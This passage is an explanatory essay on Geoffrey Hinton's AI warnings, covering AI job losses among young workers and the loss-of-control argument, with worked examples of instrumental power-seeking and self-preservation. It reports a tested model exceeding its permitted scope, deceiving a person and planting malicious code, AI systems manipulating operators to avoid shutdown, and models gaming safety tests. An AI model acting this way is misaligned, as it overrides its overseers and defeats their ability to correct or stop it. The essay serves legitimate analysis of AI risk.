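It could also be too high, since a company may prefer to blame AI than admit that business is bad. Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April 2026 that AI was taking the money for jobs, regardless of whether it was replacing the jobs themselves. His firm's monthly count of layoffs blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May and then fell to 1,265 in October. AI did not become far less capable in those months, so the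 count must partly reflect other things, such as when large companies announce cuts and what reasons they give.

Goldman's own model, which does not rely on companies' explanations, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026. The whole economy gained an average of 71,000 jobs a month that year. According to the bank, the losses were in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, it said in a memo that they were spreading into finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

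AI has also created work. Dong and Briggs estimated that construction jobs connected with data centres had grown by 319,000 above trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 from this would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the 208,000 is a count of announcements and the 319,000 is an estimate of growth above trend. The building work also ends when the data centres are finished, and a graphic designer in her fifties who loses her job to AI is unlikely to become an electrician at a data centre site in Louisiana.

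### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest evidence for Hinton's worry concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations.

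The gap has widened since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the relative decline at 16% in November 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, which layoff counts don't capture. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. Hinton drew the same distinction between replacing workers and complementing them.

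Base pay has hardly changed, however. In the translation example the remaining workers took a pay cut, but in these records employers mostly hired fewer people instead of lowering salaries.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI. It is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and allow for remote work and rising interest rates, so those factors alone do not explain it.

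Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in unemployment. They used a government survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when most new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

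Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead doesn't work in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed either. If this is common, the harm would be lower earnings and a worse start to a career, which is closer to Hinton's worry about the distribution of gains than to his forecast of massive unemployment.

### Adjustment or displacement

Economists who expect workers to adjust usually start by distinguishing tasks from jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Radiology is the standard example. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, but hospitals still employ them. According to 新品实验室, he has since admitted that he overestimated how fast computer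 vision would progress and underestimated how much of a radiologist's job consists of talking to patients and making clinical judgements.

Supporters of this view also point out that earlier technologies created jobs as well as destroying them. Hinton accepts that AI will create some, Fortune reported, but doubts that there will be enough. In the past, workers replaced by machines could move into jobs that needed thinking. If AI can do the thinking too, he told Bartlett, a person would have to be "very skilled" to have a job it could not do. This is a good reason not to rely on history alone, but it depends on AI doing whole jobs cheaply and reliably, which Hinton assumed too early in the case of radiologists.

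Goldman's economists expect near-full employment through 2027 and more displacement from AI in the years after that, according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Briggs estimated that AI could displace one worker in 11 and found that companies have historically put off automation layoffs until downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

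Older workers may suffer most when that happens. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest, with the search for a new job taking about five weeks longer. Young people have so far had more trouble getting into exposed occupations, but experienced workers have more to lose if they are laid off. If companies are waiting for a recession to make their cuts, an unemployment rate of 4.0% in a year without one is weak evidence of how many of these workers they will keep.

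## Loss of control: AI systems that take power from people

The insurer that replaced half its clerks with a chatbot could still switch the chatbot off and hire the clerks back. Loss of control would begin when the people who run an AI system could no longer stop it. Hinton explained how that might happen in several interviews in May 2023, most fully in the one that Bennett and Cuevas published. His argument has four steps:

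1. Digital systems may soon be smarter than people.
2. If a system can set its own subgoals, it will find that more power helps with almost any goal.
3. A system much smarter than people could manipulate them into giving it power.
4. Less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones, so people can't count on staying in charge.

Hinton told PBS that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic about an AI takeover.

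### An argument without a villain

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to cut waiting times and lets it work out how. The system asks to run the appointment book, then the staff rota, then the budget, and waiting times fall after each request is granted. If the managers later want the budget back, the system has a reason to resist, because waiting times would rise again if it lost control of the budget.

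The system is pursuing the goal the hospital's managers gave it. It is not acting out of malice, and the managers are not bad actors. In the example Hinton gave the BBC, Putin was in the managers' place, but well-meaning people could cause the same trouble. Laws against misuse would not help the hospital, because nobody there has misused anything.

An AI system doesn't have to be conscious to take power from people. When Bennett asked whether an AI would need some form of sentience to want power, Hinton replied that he did not want to "confuse the issue" with that. A chess program can capture a grandmaster's queen whether or not it feels anything.

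In 2026, Hinton told a summit in New York that AI companies were creating new "beings". A few days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that they were creating "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, thought that much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton was wrong about this. That seems too strong, because software that can move money or run code has the same effects whether or not it is a being. Marcus's objection is a bigger problem for Hinton's later hope that AI systems could care about people, which is harder to make sense of if they have no inner life.

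### Whether digital systems will be smarter than people

Hinton based his forecast on a comparison with the brain. He told Bennett that the brain runs on about 30 watts and has about 100 trillion connections, while a large AI system takes about a megawatt to train and has only about a trillion connections, yet knows perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. If these rough figures are right, each of the system's connections holds about 100,000 times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain. Hinton concluded that the system's learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts its connections, was probably better than the brain's.

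But a large language model also holds more facts because it was trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. People can learn from much less, as when a child learns what a giraffe is from one picture book. The brain also uses its connections for things a chatbot doesn't do, such as balancing on a bicycle. The comparison is good evidence that digital networks can store facts compactly, but weaker evidence that they learn better in general.

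Hinton's point that copies of a model can pool what they learn is harder to answer. On PBS, he estimated that copies exchange trillions of bits a second, while people exchange hundreds through sentences. At 300 bits a second, a person would have to talk nonstop for about a century to pass on a trillion bits. However, companies mostly do this sharing during training, and the chatbots people used in May 2023 did not adjust their connections after every conversation.

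Metz reported that many of Hinton's students and colleagues considered the threat hypothetical. Hinton partly agreed. He told the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people "as far as I can tell", and that GPT-4 did not reason as well as a person. But he was worried about the rate of progress. If it takes many years to learn how to control a system smarter than people, researchers have to start before such systems exist.

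Since then, the evidence for Hinton's view has grown. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because, as Hinton said at the New York summit, an AI system can invent conjectures, test them and learn from its failures without any new data from outside. A system learning to run a hospital would have to wait to see how its decisions affected patients.

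Hinton has also changed his estimate of when such systems might arrive. He once expected them to be 30 to 50 years away, but in May 2023 he said it might be only five. He also mentioned about five years on PBS, but as the limit of how far ahead anyone could see, not as a date by which AI would overtake people. He compared predicting the future to looking into fog, where everything is clear up to a certain distance and then there is "a kind of wall".

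Worth reported that at the Ai4 conference in 2025, Hinton said it would be "maybe five, maybe ten years" before AI surpassed people in most domains. His shortest estimate from 2023 would have left about three years. But that December he told Jany Hejuan Zhao, a Chinese media executive, in an interview that so much money and talent was going into AI that superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) would arrive "even sooner than I expected". He said this even though GPT-5, OpenAI's big release of that year, had disappointed him, according to Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025).

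### Whether having goals leads to seeking power

According to Brown, Hinton told the EmTech audience that AI systems lack the motives evolution gave people, such as finding food and staying alive. He instead used subgoals to explain why an AI system might try to gain power.

Hinton's example was that someone who wants to get to the airport sets a subgoal of finding a taxi. Power, unlike a taxi, is useful for nearly every goal, so a system that can choose its own subgoals would "quite quickly" find that getting more power makes everything else easier, even if the goal people gave it was reasonable.

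The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, years before Hinton's warnings, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers call it instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same instruments for reaching them. Staying switched on is another such instrument, since a system that is turned off can't achieve anything. *Are we creating alien beings?*, dig.watch's summary of one of Hinton's later talks, lists self-preservation alongside power.

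Critics doubt that power-seeking follows so easily from having a goal. Power takes effort to get, and most goals don't require much power. A traveller trying to catch a flight, for example, would find it much easier to call a taxi than to take over the city's traffic lights.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of when this reply works. Suppose an AI system has to get a traveller to the airport. A taxi gives a 95% chance of catching the flight, and controlling the traffic lights would raise that to 99%. But if the system tries to seize the lights, there is a 10% risk that someone notices and switches it off, and then the traveller misses the flight. Trying to seize the lights therefore gives only about an 89% chance of catching the flight (90% of 99%), so the taxi is the better choice.

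Now suppose the system becomes more skilful, and the risk that someone notices falls to 1%. Seizing the lights then works 98% of the time, which is more often than the taxi does. It becomes the better option once the risk drops below about 4%. The system's goal is the same as before, and it has become dangerous only because it is more capable. An engineer could prevent this by making the system treat the seizure itself as seriously bad, but would have to do the same for every other harmful shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

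A more basic doubt is whether AI systems pursue goals this relentlessly at all. People don't, since most of them could achieve more with more power but relax in the evenings instead of seeking it. A large language model learns from what people write, so it might pick up their restraint along with their knowledge. But companies also train models to succeed at tasks, and that training can reward any method that works.

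Tests in 2026 gave some support to Hinton's worries about AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was measuring the hacking skills of a model called Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in one case the model deceived a person who was obstructing it.

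The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and it was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. It was trying to complete the task they had set, not to gain lasting power. But the incident shows that a system can take harmful steps towards a goal without anyone telling it to. Critics in 2023 could most easily dismiss this part of Hinton's argument as speculation.

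Hinton also worried in 2023 that "sooner or later" someone would give AI systems the ability to create subgoals, though he noted that some versions of ChatGPT could already do this. By 2025 companies were selling AI agents, which carry out tasks in the world as well as answer questions. Hinton told Zhao that an agent able to spend your money or negotiate with another agent was "a lot more worrisome" than an AI that only made suggestions.

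### Whether a smarter system could talk people into it

Hinton thought that keeping an AI system much smarter than people away from anything important might not make it safe, because it could persuade people to do things for it. He compared people to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise they could refuse both. He also pointed out that somebody can "invade a building in Washington" without going there, apparently referring to Donald Trump and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

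Hinton expected AI systems to learn manipulation from the human writing they are trained on, which includes Machiavelli and a vast number of novels. These systems can also write computer programs, and Hinton told CNN that a system would use this skill to find "ways of getting around restrictions we put on it" (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*).

However, being intelligent is not the same as being persuasive. Many brilliant doctors cannot get their relatives to stop smoking. People also become harder to persuade when they know somebody wants something from them, and a bank can require two signatures on a large payment no matter how charming the requester is.

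These obstacles would stop many attempts, but a system that talks to millions of people can try many times, and it may need to manipulate only one person with the right password. Or it may not have to manipulate anyone. In the hospital example, the managers hand over the budget because the system is good at managing it, and people give an agent their credit card to save time. Hinton's argument would still hold if he had overestimated how persuasive AI could become, as long as people keep giving it more to do.

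*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a lecture in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. Christiano said that an AI system could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing it.

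Suspicion between countries could undermine Hinton's most hopeful claim, that they would cooperate against an AI takeover because it would be bad for all of them. Even if the United States and China both hated the idea of losing control to an AI system, each might suspect that the system causing trouble was working for the other.

### Whether the less intelligent can stay in charge

Hinton told CNN that there are "very few examples" of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent. Most workplaces seem to provide examples, though. Hospital boards employ surgeons who are cleverer than they are, and presidents give orders to generals.

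But these differences in intelligence are small, and the cleverer person usually has reasons to obey. The surgeon needs a salary and can lose her licence, and other surgeons can check her work. In November 2026 Hinton compared people overseeing a superintelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said the difference in intelligence could be much greater.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and led AI research at Meta for many years, makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People want status because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build that desire into a machine. They could build AI systems that can act only to meet the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. If he is right, it hardly matters how few examples nature offers, because engineers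 can design the systems they want to control, which animals could never do with other animals.

Hinton agrees that AI systems do not have people's built-in motives. But he thinks they could still seek power as a means to some other goal, so removing the desire to dominate would not be enough. LeCun's guardrails might deal with this, but they would have to cover every way of gaining too much power, and the system would have to predict the effects of its actions well enough to stay within them.

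Companies have also not built the leading systems this way. They train a large language model on text and then reward it for, among other things, answers that people rate highly. Hinton said in November 2026 that getting answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". A model might learn only to look helpful, and it would earn the same reward as a helpful one for as long as the raters couldn't tell the difference.

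Hinton told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that the research question was how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that "nobody knows the answer". On PBS he proposed dividing money roughly equally between making AI more powerful and keeping it under control, and estimated that the split was then about 99 to 1. He thought developers should run many small experiments on each system before it could get out of control, because philosophers speculating about it would not notice what actually went wrong.

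### The baby and the mother

By August 2025 Hinton had a more specific idea. He told Zhao that a baby controlling its mother was the only exception he knew of to his rule about intelligence. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares what happens to it. Evolution strongly favored this arrangement because babies would not survive without it.

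Hinton therefore proposed that companies give AI systems "maternal instincts". People would stop trying to dominate systems smarter than themselves and instead try to make those systems care about them. "We are the babies," he said, "and the AI is the mother." He expected the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea because they assume people must remain in charge.

A superintelligent system could presumably delete its maternal instinct by rewriting its own code. Hinton answered that most mothers would not turn off their maternal instincts even if they could, because they know the baby would suffer. An AI system that cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring. If one system turned out badly anyway, he thought people would be too weak to restrain it and other AI mothers would have to do it.

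This is a good answer if companies get the instinct right. If they get it slightly wrong, the system could care about something other than people's welfare. It would also resist having its goals changed, because it would then do less for what it cares about, so companies might not get a second attempt.

Hinton also did not explain how to create the instinct, so his proposal describes what successful alignment would look like but not how to achieve it. Evolution produced the instinct over millions of years, and it sometimes fails even in human mothers. No one knows how to define genuine care as a training reward, and a system rewarded for behaving like a mother might only imitate one. The proposal still differs from LeCun's guardrails, which limit what a system may do, because an instinct would change the system's goals.

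The proposal also gives up human control, which Hinton's warnings in 2023 were meant to protect. A baby influences its mother, but she has the final say on where they live and what it eats. Babies grow up and take charge of their own lives, but people might remain less intelligent than AI permanently. Permanently losing control over humanity's future is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, even if nobody dies. Hinton seems to have decided that living under a kind superintelligence is the best outcome people can realistically hope for.

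Christiano would probably consider it a takeover if a caring AI mother would not let her children overrule her. In a takeover, as he defines it in a passage quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano said this would end human self-determination even if people survived.

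### The evidence by late 2026

Christiano gave his definition in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, an AI safety series that Hinton hosts in Toronto. He told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He thought the chance of a takeover in that time was "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible. On a podcast published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation's board.

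At the same lectures, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" were "two very different things". Earlier in the year, Lichtenberg reported that Hinton saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Christiano's estimate of about 50% is much higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because Hinton's covers only extinction, and people could lose control without dying out.

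Neither man calculated his figure from data. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, described the science of loss of control as "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may overstate how safe a system is.

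Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models was low. It first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm without somebody noticing. It conceded that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believed, and might change suddenly as models grew.

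METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the company's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their conclusion is therefore hard to dismiss as either alarmism or public relations.

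As models improve, Hinton's argument gives people less reason to rely on Anthropic's first claim, about the limits of its models' capabilities, than on its other claims. In the airport example, the system called a taxi because it would probably have been caught at the traffic lights. If limited capability is the main thing keeping today's models safe, each improvement in capability makes them less safe unless alignment and monitoring also improve.

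AI may also start to improve faster, because companies increasingly use it to do AI research. METR assessed this risk separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

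## Statements in which Hinton himself joined the worries

Reporters did some of the merging, but Hinton also combined the worries himself. On PBS, he called an AI takeover "a very different threat" from lost jobs and fake videos, but in other interviews that month he told stories that included both a human villain and a machine slipping out of control. Even a reporter who quoted those stories word for word would have presented the two worries together.

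### Putin and the robots' subgoals

After Hinton told Metz about "bad actors" using AI for "bad things", the BBC asked him to elaborate. He described "a kind of worst-case scenario" in which somebody like Putin gave robots the ability to create their own subgoals. He warned that the robots might eventually create subgoals like "I need to get more power". Fortune (2023) retold this as chatbots beginning to seek power.

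In this story, a person's choice begins the harm and the machine's behaviour completes it. The story is hard to classify as misuse or loss of control because Hinton did not say whose power the robots would be increasing. If they seized a power station because the Russian army needed it, they would be serving Putin, which would be misuse. If they then kept it from Putin too, that would be loss of control, and he would be one of its victims.

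The second version fits Hinton's other remarks better. Robots that captured power stations as ordered would be effective weapons, but hardly the worst case he could imagine. He also told the story without Putin. At EmTech Digital the next day, "someone" gave AI systems subgoals, and on 5 May he told Bennett that a system might seek power in pursuit of "a perfectly reasonable goal". The BBC scenario therefore belongs with his worries about loss of control. Putin is probably in it because the BBC had asked about bad actors, though a reckless ruler might also be the first to take the risk.

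Yoshua Bengio has also put deliberate and accidental causes under one heading, "potentially rogue AIs", with scenarios ranging from genocidal behaviour by people to a catastrophe nobody intended. The heading is useful for thinking about what a dangerous system could do, but less useful for deciding whom or what to guard against.

### Robots that work out how to kill

Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that Putin would not hesitate to make "hyper-intelligent robots with the goal of killing Ukrainians". Nguyen reports in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis'* that Hinton added that anyone who wanted the robots to be good at this would let them work out how to do it rather than "micromanage them".

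That freedom makes the remark hard to classify, because a robot with the same goal and the same freedom can either do what an army wants or escape its control. Suppose an army orders a robot to hold a bridge and lets it decide how. If the robot picks its own hiding place and shoots at approaching soldiers, it is doing what the army wants. If the army later orders it to withdraw and it stays, because leaving would mean losing the bridge, the army has lost control of it.

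Hinton's remark is only about robots that kill the people their makers want dead, so it describes misuse. In the same interview, he treated subgoals as a worry "even if a bad actor doesn't seize the machines". *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) reproduces the passage, in which he imagined robots rerouting electricity to their own chips and copying themselves. He again separated misuse from the danger of AI itself in June 2023, at the Collision technology conference in Toronto. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* reports that he listed "battle robots" and existential risk separately among six risks.

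By 2025 he had given a reason why building such robots could also make loss of control more likely. In the podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (One Decision, 2025), he said that the makers of a battle robot would want to give it goals like "don't get wiped out". They would also want it to have something like the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, so that it would run away from a bigger robot. Unlike the AI system in the hospital example, a battle robot would have self-preservation built in from the start, and might act on it when its own side tried to switch it off.

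### Manipulation by people and by machines

Hinton described manipulation both as something bad actors do with AI and as something AI might do for itself. He spoke of bad actors "manipulating electorates", and he told Bennett and Cuevas' programme that an AI system might start "manipulating us into giving it more power". Smithsonian Magazine put the two together in one paragraph. Hinton also linked the two by using a human politician, Trump, to illustrate what a machine could do. According to Brown, Hinton said at EmTech that systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

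Manipulation by AI is misuse when a campaign uses a chatbot to keep its opponent's supporters at home, and loss of control when a system talks its operators out of switching it off. Hinton gave the second example on the *One Decision* podcast when a host, Kate McCann, asked whether people could just turn AI off at the wall. He said that a more intelligent system would talk to whoever was in charge of the button, and that AI was already about as persuasive as a person.

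If he was right about that, it supports both worries, but not equally. Suppose a message persuades one person in 100. A propagandist who sends it to a million voters changes 10,000 votes, which could decide a close election. An AI system that needs two operators to agree, each with the same one-in-100 chance of giving in, succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. It might do better if it could study the operators and try again. An experiment on voters could show that AI can persuade people when asked to, but researchers would need other evidence to show that it would try to do so for its own ends.

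### "It's the combination"

Bennett asked Hinton whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it. "It's the combination," Hinton replied. He then explained only the part about people, saying that defence departments might want machines built to kill.

His answer is hard to classify because "combination" could mean that people cause some of the dangers and technology causes others, or that each danger needs both. His example supports the second meaning, at least for weapons, since robot soldiers require both a government that wants to kill and a machine that can. Robot soldiers are an example of misuse because the machine would follow the rule its makers gave it.

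Hinton had connected the worries more usefully at EmTech two days earlier. He brought up bad actors who want robot soldiers to explain that the alignment problem seemed so hard to him because, even if researchers found a solution, a defence department might decide not to use it.

Hinton had given a clearer answer to Bennett's question earlier at that event. In the machine transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he says that "it's the politics we need to fix for things like employment", whereas for the existential threat people have to work out how to keep control of the technology. This answer gives each danger its own remedy, which "the combination" does not.

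### Competition between companies and countries

Hinton often cited competition to explain why nobody would stop developing AI, though it was not among the six risks he named at Collision. Metz reported that Hinton believed the race between Google, Microsoft and others would become global.

At EmTech, Hinton explained how the race had changed Google's behaviour. Google had developed both transformers, the design behind large language models, and diffusion models, which can generate images. For several years from about 2017 it held them back from the public because it feared for its reputation and knew there could be bad consequences. Hinton called this period a "holiday" and said it was possible only while there was a single leader. Once OpenAI had built similar systems and Microsoft had decided to release them, he said, Google "didn't have really much choice".

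A race like this can make all of Hinton's worries worse, because scammers get powerful tools sooner, workers have less time to retrain, and developers have less time to test whether they can control a system before releasing it. Governments face similar pressure. Hinton said at EmTech that they would not stop developing AI, if only because it would be used in weapons.

But competition is a cause of the dangers rather than another danger of the same kind, because it does not itself deceive anyone, put anyone out of work or take power from people. It can also do some good, such as by lowering what translation agencies charge. And if Google had kept its lead, the world would have been safer only for as long as Google remained careful.

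### What a link between two worries can support

Two dangers can differ in kind even when one causes the other. For example, a flood can cause a power cut, and a newspaper has good reason to report both in one story, but a photograph of a flooded street does not show that the power is out.

In a June 2025 interview with Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that misuse and an AI takeover were "two completely different kinds of risk". Later in the interview he agreed that risks could combine in "combinatorially many" ways. For example, a superintelligent AI that wanted to get rid of people might make a virus, the same weapon he feared a small cult might make. If a cult did make one, that would show that the weapon was feasible, but not that an AI system would ever want to use it.

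Evidence about people may be little help in predicting what machines would do in the BBC scenario, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some ruler lets robots create their own subgoals, a 10% chance that those robots then seek power for themselves, and a 50% chance that nobody can stop them if they do. The chance of all three is 4.5%. Evidence that a ruler is certain to take the first step would raise it only to 5%. Most of the uncertainty is about how the robots would behave, which Putin's record in Ukraine doesn't help predict.

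A remedy for one of Hinton's worries does not automatically address the others. He thinks media organisations could learn to sign their genuine videos, much as early printers put their names on their work. But he said in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) that "the solution to that problem doesn't solve the other problems".

On the *One Decision* podcast, Hinton said the only hope was to develop powerful, benevolent AI systems that could control the malicious ones made by bad actors. Protection against misuse would then depend on solving alignment, because a guardian system that nobody could control would itself be dangerous. His podcast statement was a change from June 2023, when he told the Collision audience he was "not convinced" that a good AI trying to stop a bad one could get control.

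### A test with three questions

Three questions help to sort stories that mix people and machines. Who intends the harm? Does the system do what its user wants? Would the harm still happen if the user didn't want to hurt anyone?

| Case | Who intends the harm? | Does the system do what its user wants? | Would a well-meaning user prevent it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin's robots decide they need more power | Putin may intend other harm, but nobody intends this | At first, then no | No | Loss of control |
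| Hyper-intelligent robots kill Ukrainians | The state that builds them | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| A propagandist manipulates voters with AI | The propagandist | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| An AI system manipulates its operators | No person | No | No | Loss of control |
| "The combination": a defence department builds in a rule to kill | The defence department | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| Companies and countries race | Usually nobody | Sometimes | Not alone | A cause of every worry |

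Only people count as answers to the first question. Hinton's wording can obscure this because he used "bad actor" for both people and AI, though he distinguished them clearly when he told Rogelberg that bad actors misusing AI were very different from "AI itself becoming a bad actor".

Will Douglas Heaven, who interviewed Hinton at EmTech, asked him whether people would be safe if there were no bad actors, which is close to the third question. "I don't know," Hinton said, according to Coconote. He added that people would be safer than in a world with bad intentions and a political system too broken to keep assault rifles away from teenage boys. So he thought bad actors added to the danger of a takeover, but he would not say the danger would disappear without them.

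Job losses produce a different set of answers. For the insurer that replaced half its clerks, they are "nobody", "yes" and "no".

The questions are most useful when two harms look the same from outside. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted a cyberattack in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group intended the harm and used the tool to attempt it, so this was misuse. Egypt Independent reported that in tests by the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model used fake identities and tried to plant malicious code. The testers had not asked for that and meant no harm, so the incident was closer to loss of control.

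Hinton found the test incidents "somewhat scary" and predicted "lots of nasty cyberattacks". He pointed out that a defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. This holds whether the attacker is a spy or a model exceeding its instructions, and a bank can protect itself from both by fixing the same software weakness. Anthropic, however, has to know which one it faces, because banning a customer would stop the spy but would not change how the model behaves.

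## Which worry Hinton left Google to talk about

Even reporters who kept Hinton's worries apart disagreed about which was the main one. PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023) reported that he "primarily focused" on false information when he spoke to the *Times*. Five months later, Hogg wrote that Hinton's biggest worry was the job market. Toronto Life's late-2023 profile, *Rage Against the Machine*, linked his resignation to "the existential threat of AI".

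These reports conflict less than they seem to, because a "main worry" can mean the danger people have to act on soonest, the one that would do the most damage if it happened, or the one that gets the least attention for its size. Somebody with a large audience may choose to talk about a danger only because it is neglected.

Suppose a surveyor inspects an old house and finds a leaking roof and a slowly growing crack in the foundations. The leak is more urgent because rain will come into the bedroom tonight, but the crack is more serious because the house could fall down. If the seller has already pointed out the leak, the surveyor may spend most of the visit talking about the crack, but that does not mean the roof can wait.

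### What he feared before May 2023

Hinton used to worry mainly about what people would do with AI. In 2015 *The New Yorker* quoted his prediction that political systems would use it to terrorise people. He thought then that AI smarter than people was decades away. A year later he told the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* that a backhoe can "knock your head off", but that it would be silly not to develop backhoes for that reason. He said bad things could happen if "evil people" used any new technology, but that this was more a question of politics. *PC Gamer* contrasted this interview with his new warnings in May 2023. He told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat".

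Hinton's remark to CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity was more casual than the quotation suggests. The interviewer asked for a probability and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, said the chance was somewhere between 0% and 100%, and then added the words that other outlets repeated. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could have given the same answer.

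He then said he was worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible. Shortly before, he had said that Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them. When the interviewer asked whether AI much smarter than people could be a massive danger, Hinton said he shared the concern "a bit" and brought up Putin again. In March he took the possibility of extinction seriously, but he still talked more about bad rulers than about machines with aims of their own.

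### The week of his resignation

Metz called false photos, videos and text Hinton's "immediate concern", describing when the harm would come. PetaPixel's phrase "primarily focused" is a claim about emphasis, which is harder to support. In the same *Times* article, Hinton said that companies should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it", a remark that PC Gamer put in its headline. This warning doesn't fit fake photos well, because the people who make them already have the control over the software that they need.

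Smithsonian Magazine reported both worries that week without ranking them. It described fake content as the immediate concern and quoted Hinton telling CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle" about how to stop AI systems "getting control over us". In another interview, which Fortune quoted on 2 May, he said he wanted to discuss "A.I. safety issues", which could mean almost any of the dangers, without worrying about Google's business.

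Hinton gave the clearest answer on 5 May, when Geoff Bennett asked him what the risks were. He listed fake news, polarisation, and job losses, with gains that might go only to the rich, then added bias and discrimination. He said many other people were already discussing these risks, and he wanted to talk about "a different risk", that of superintelligent AI taking control from people.

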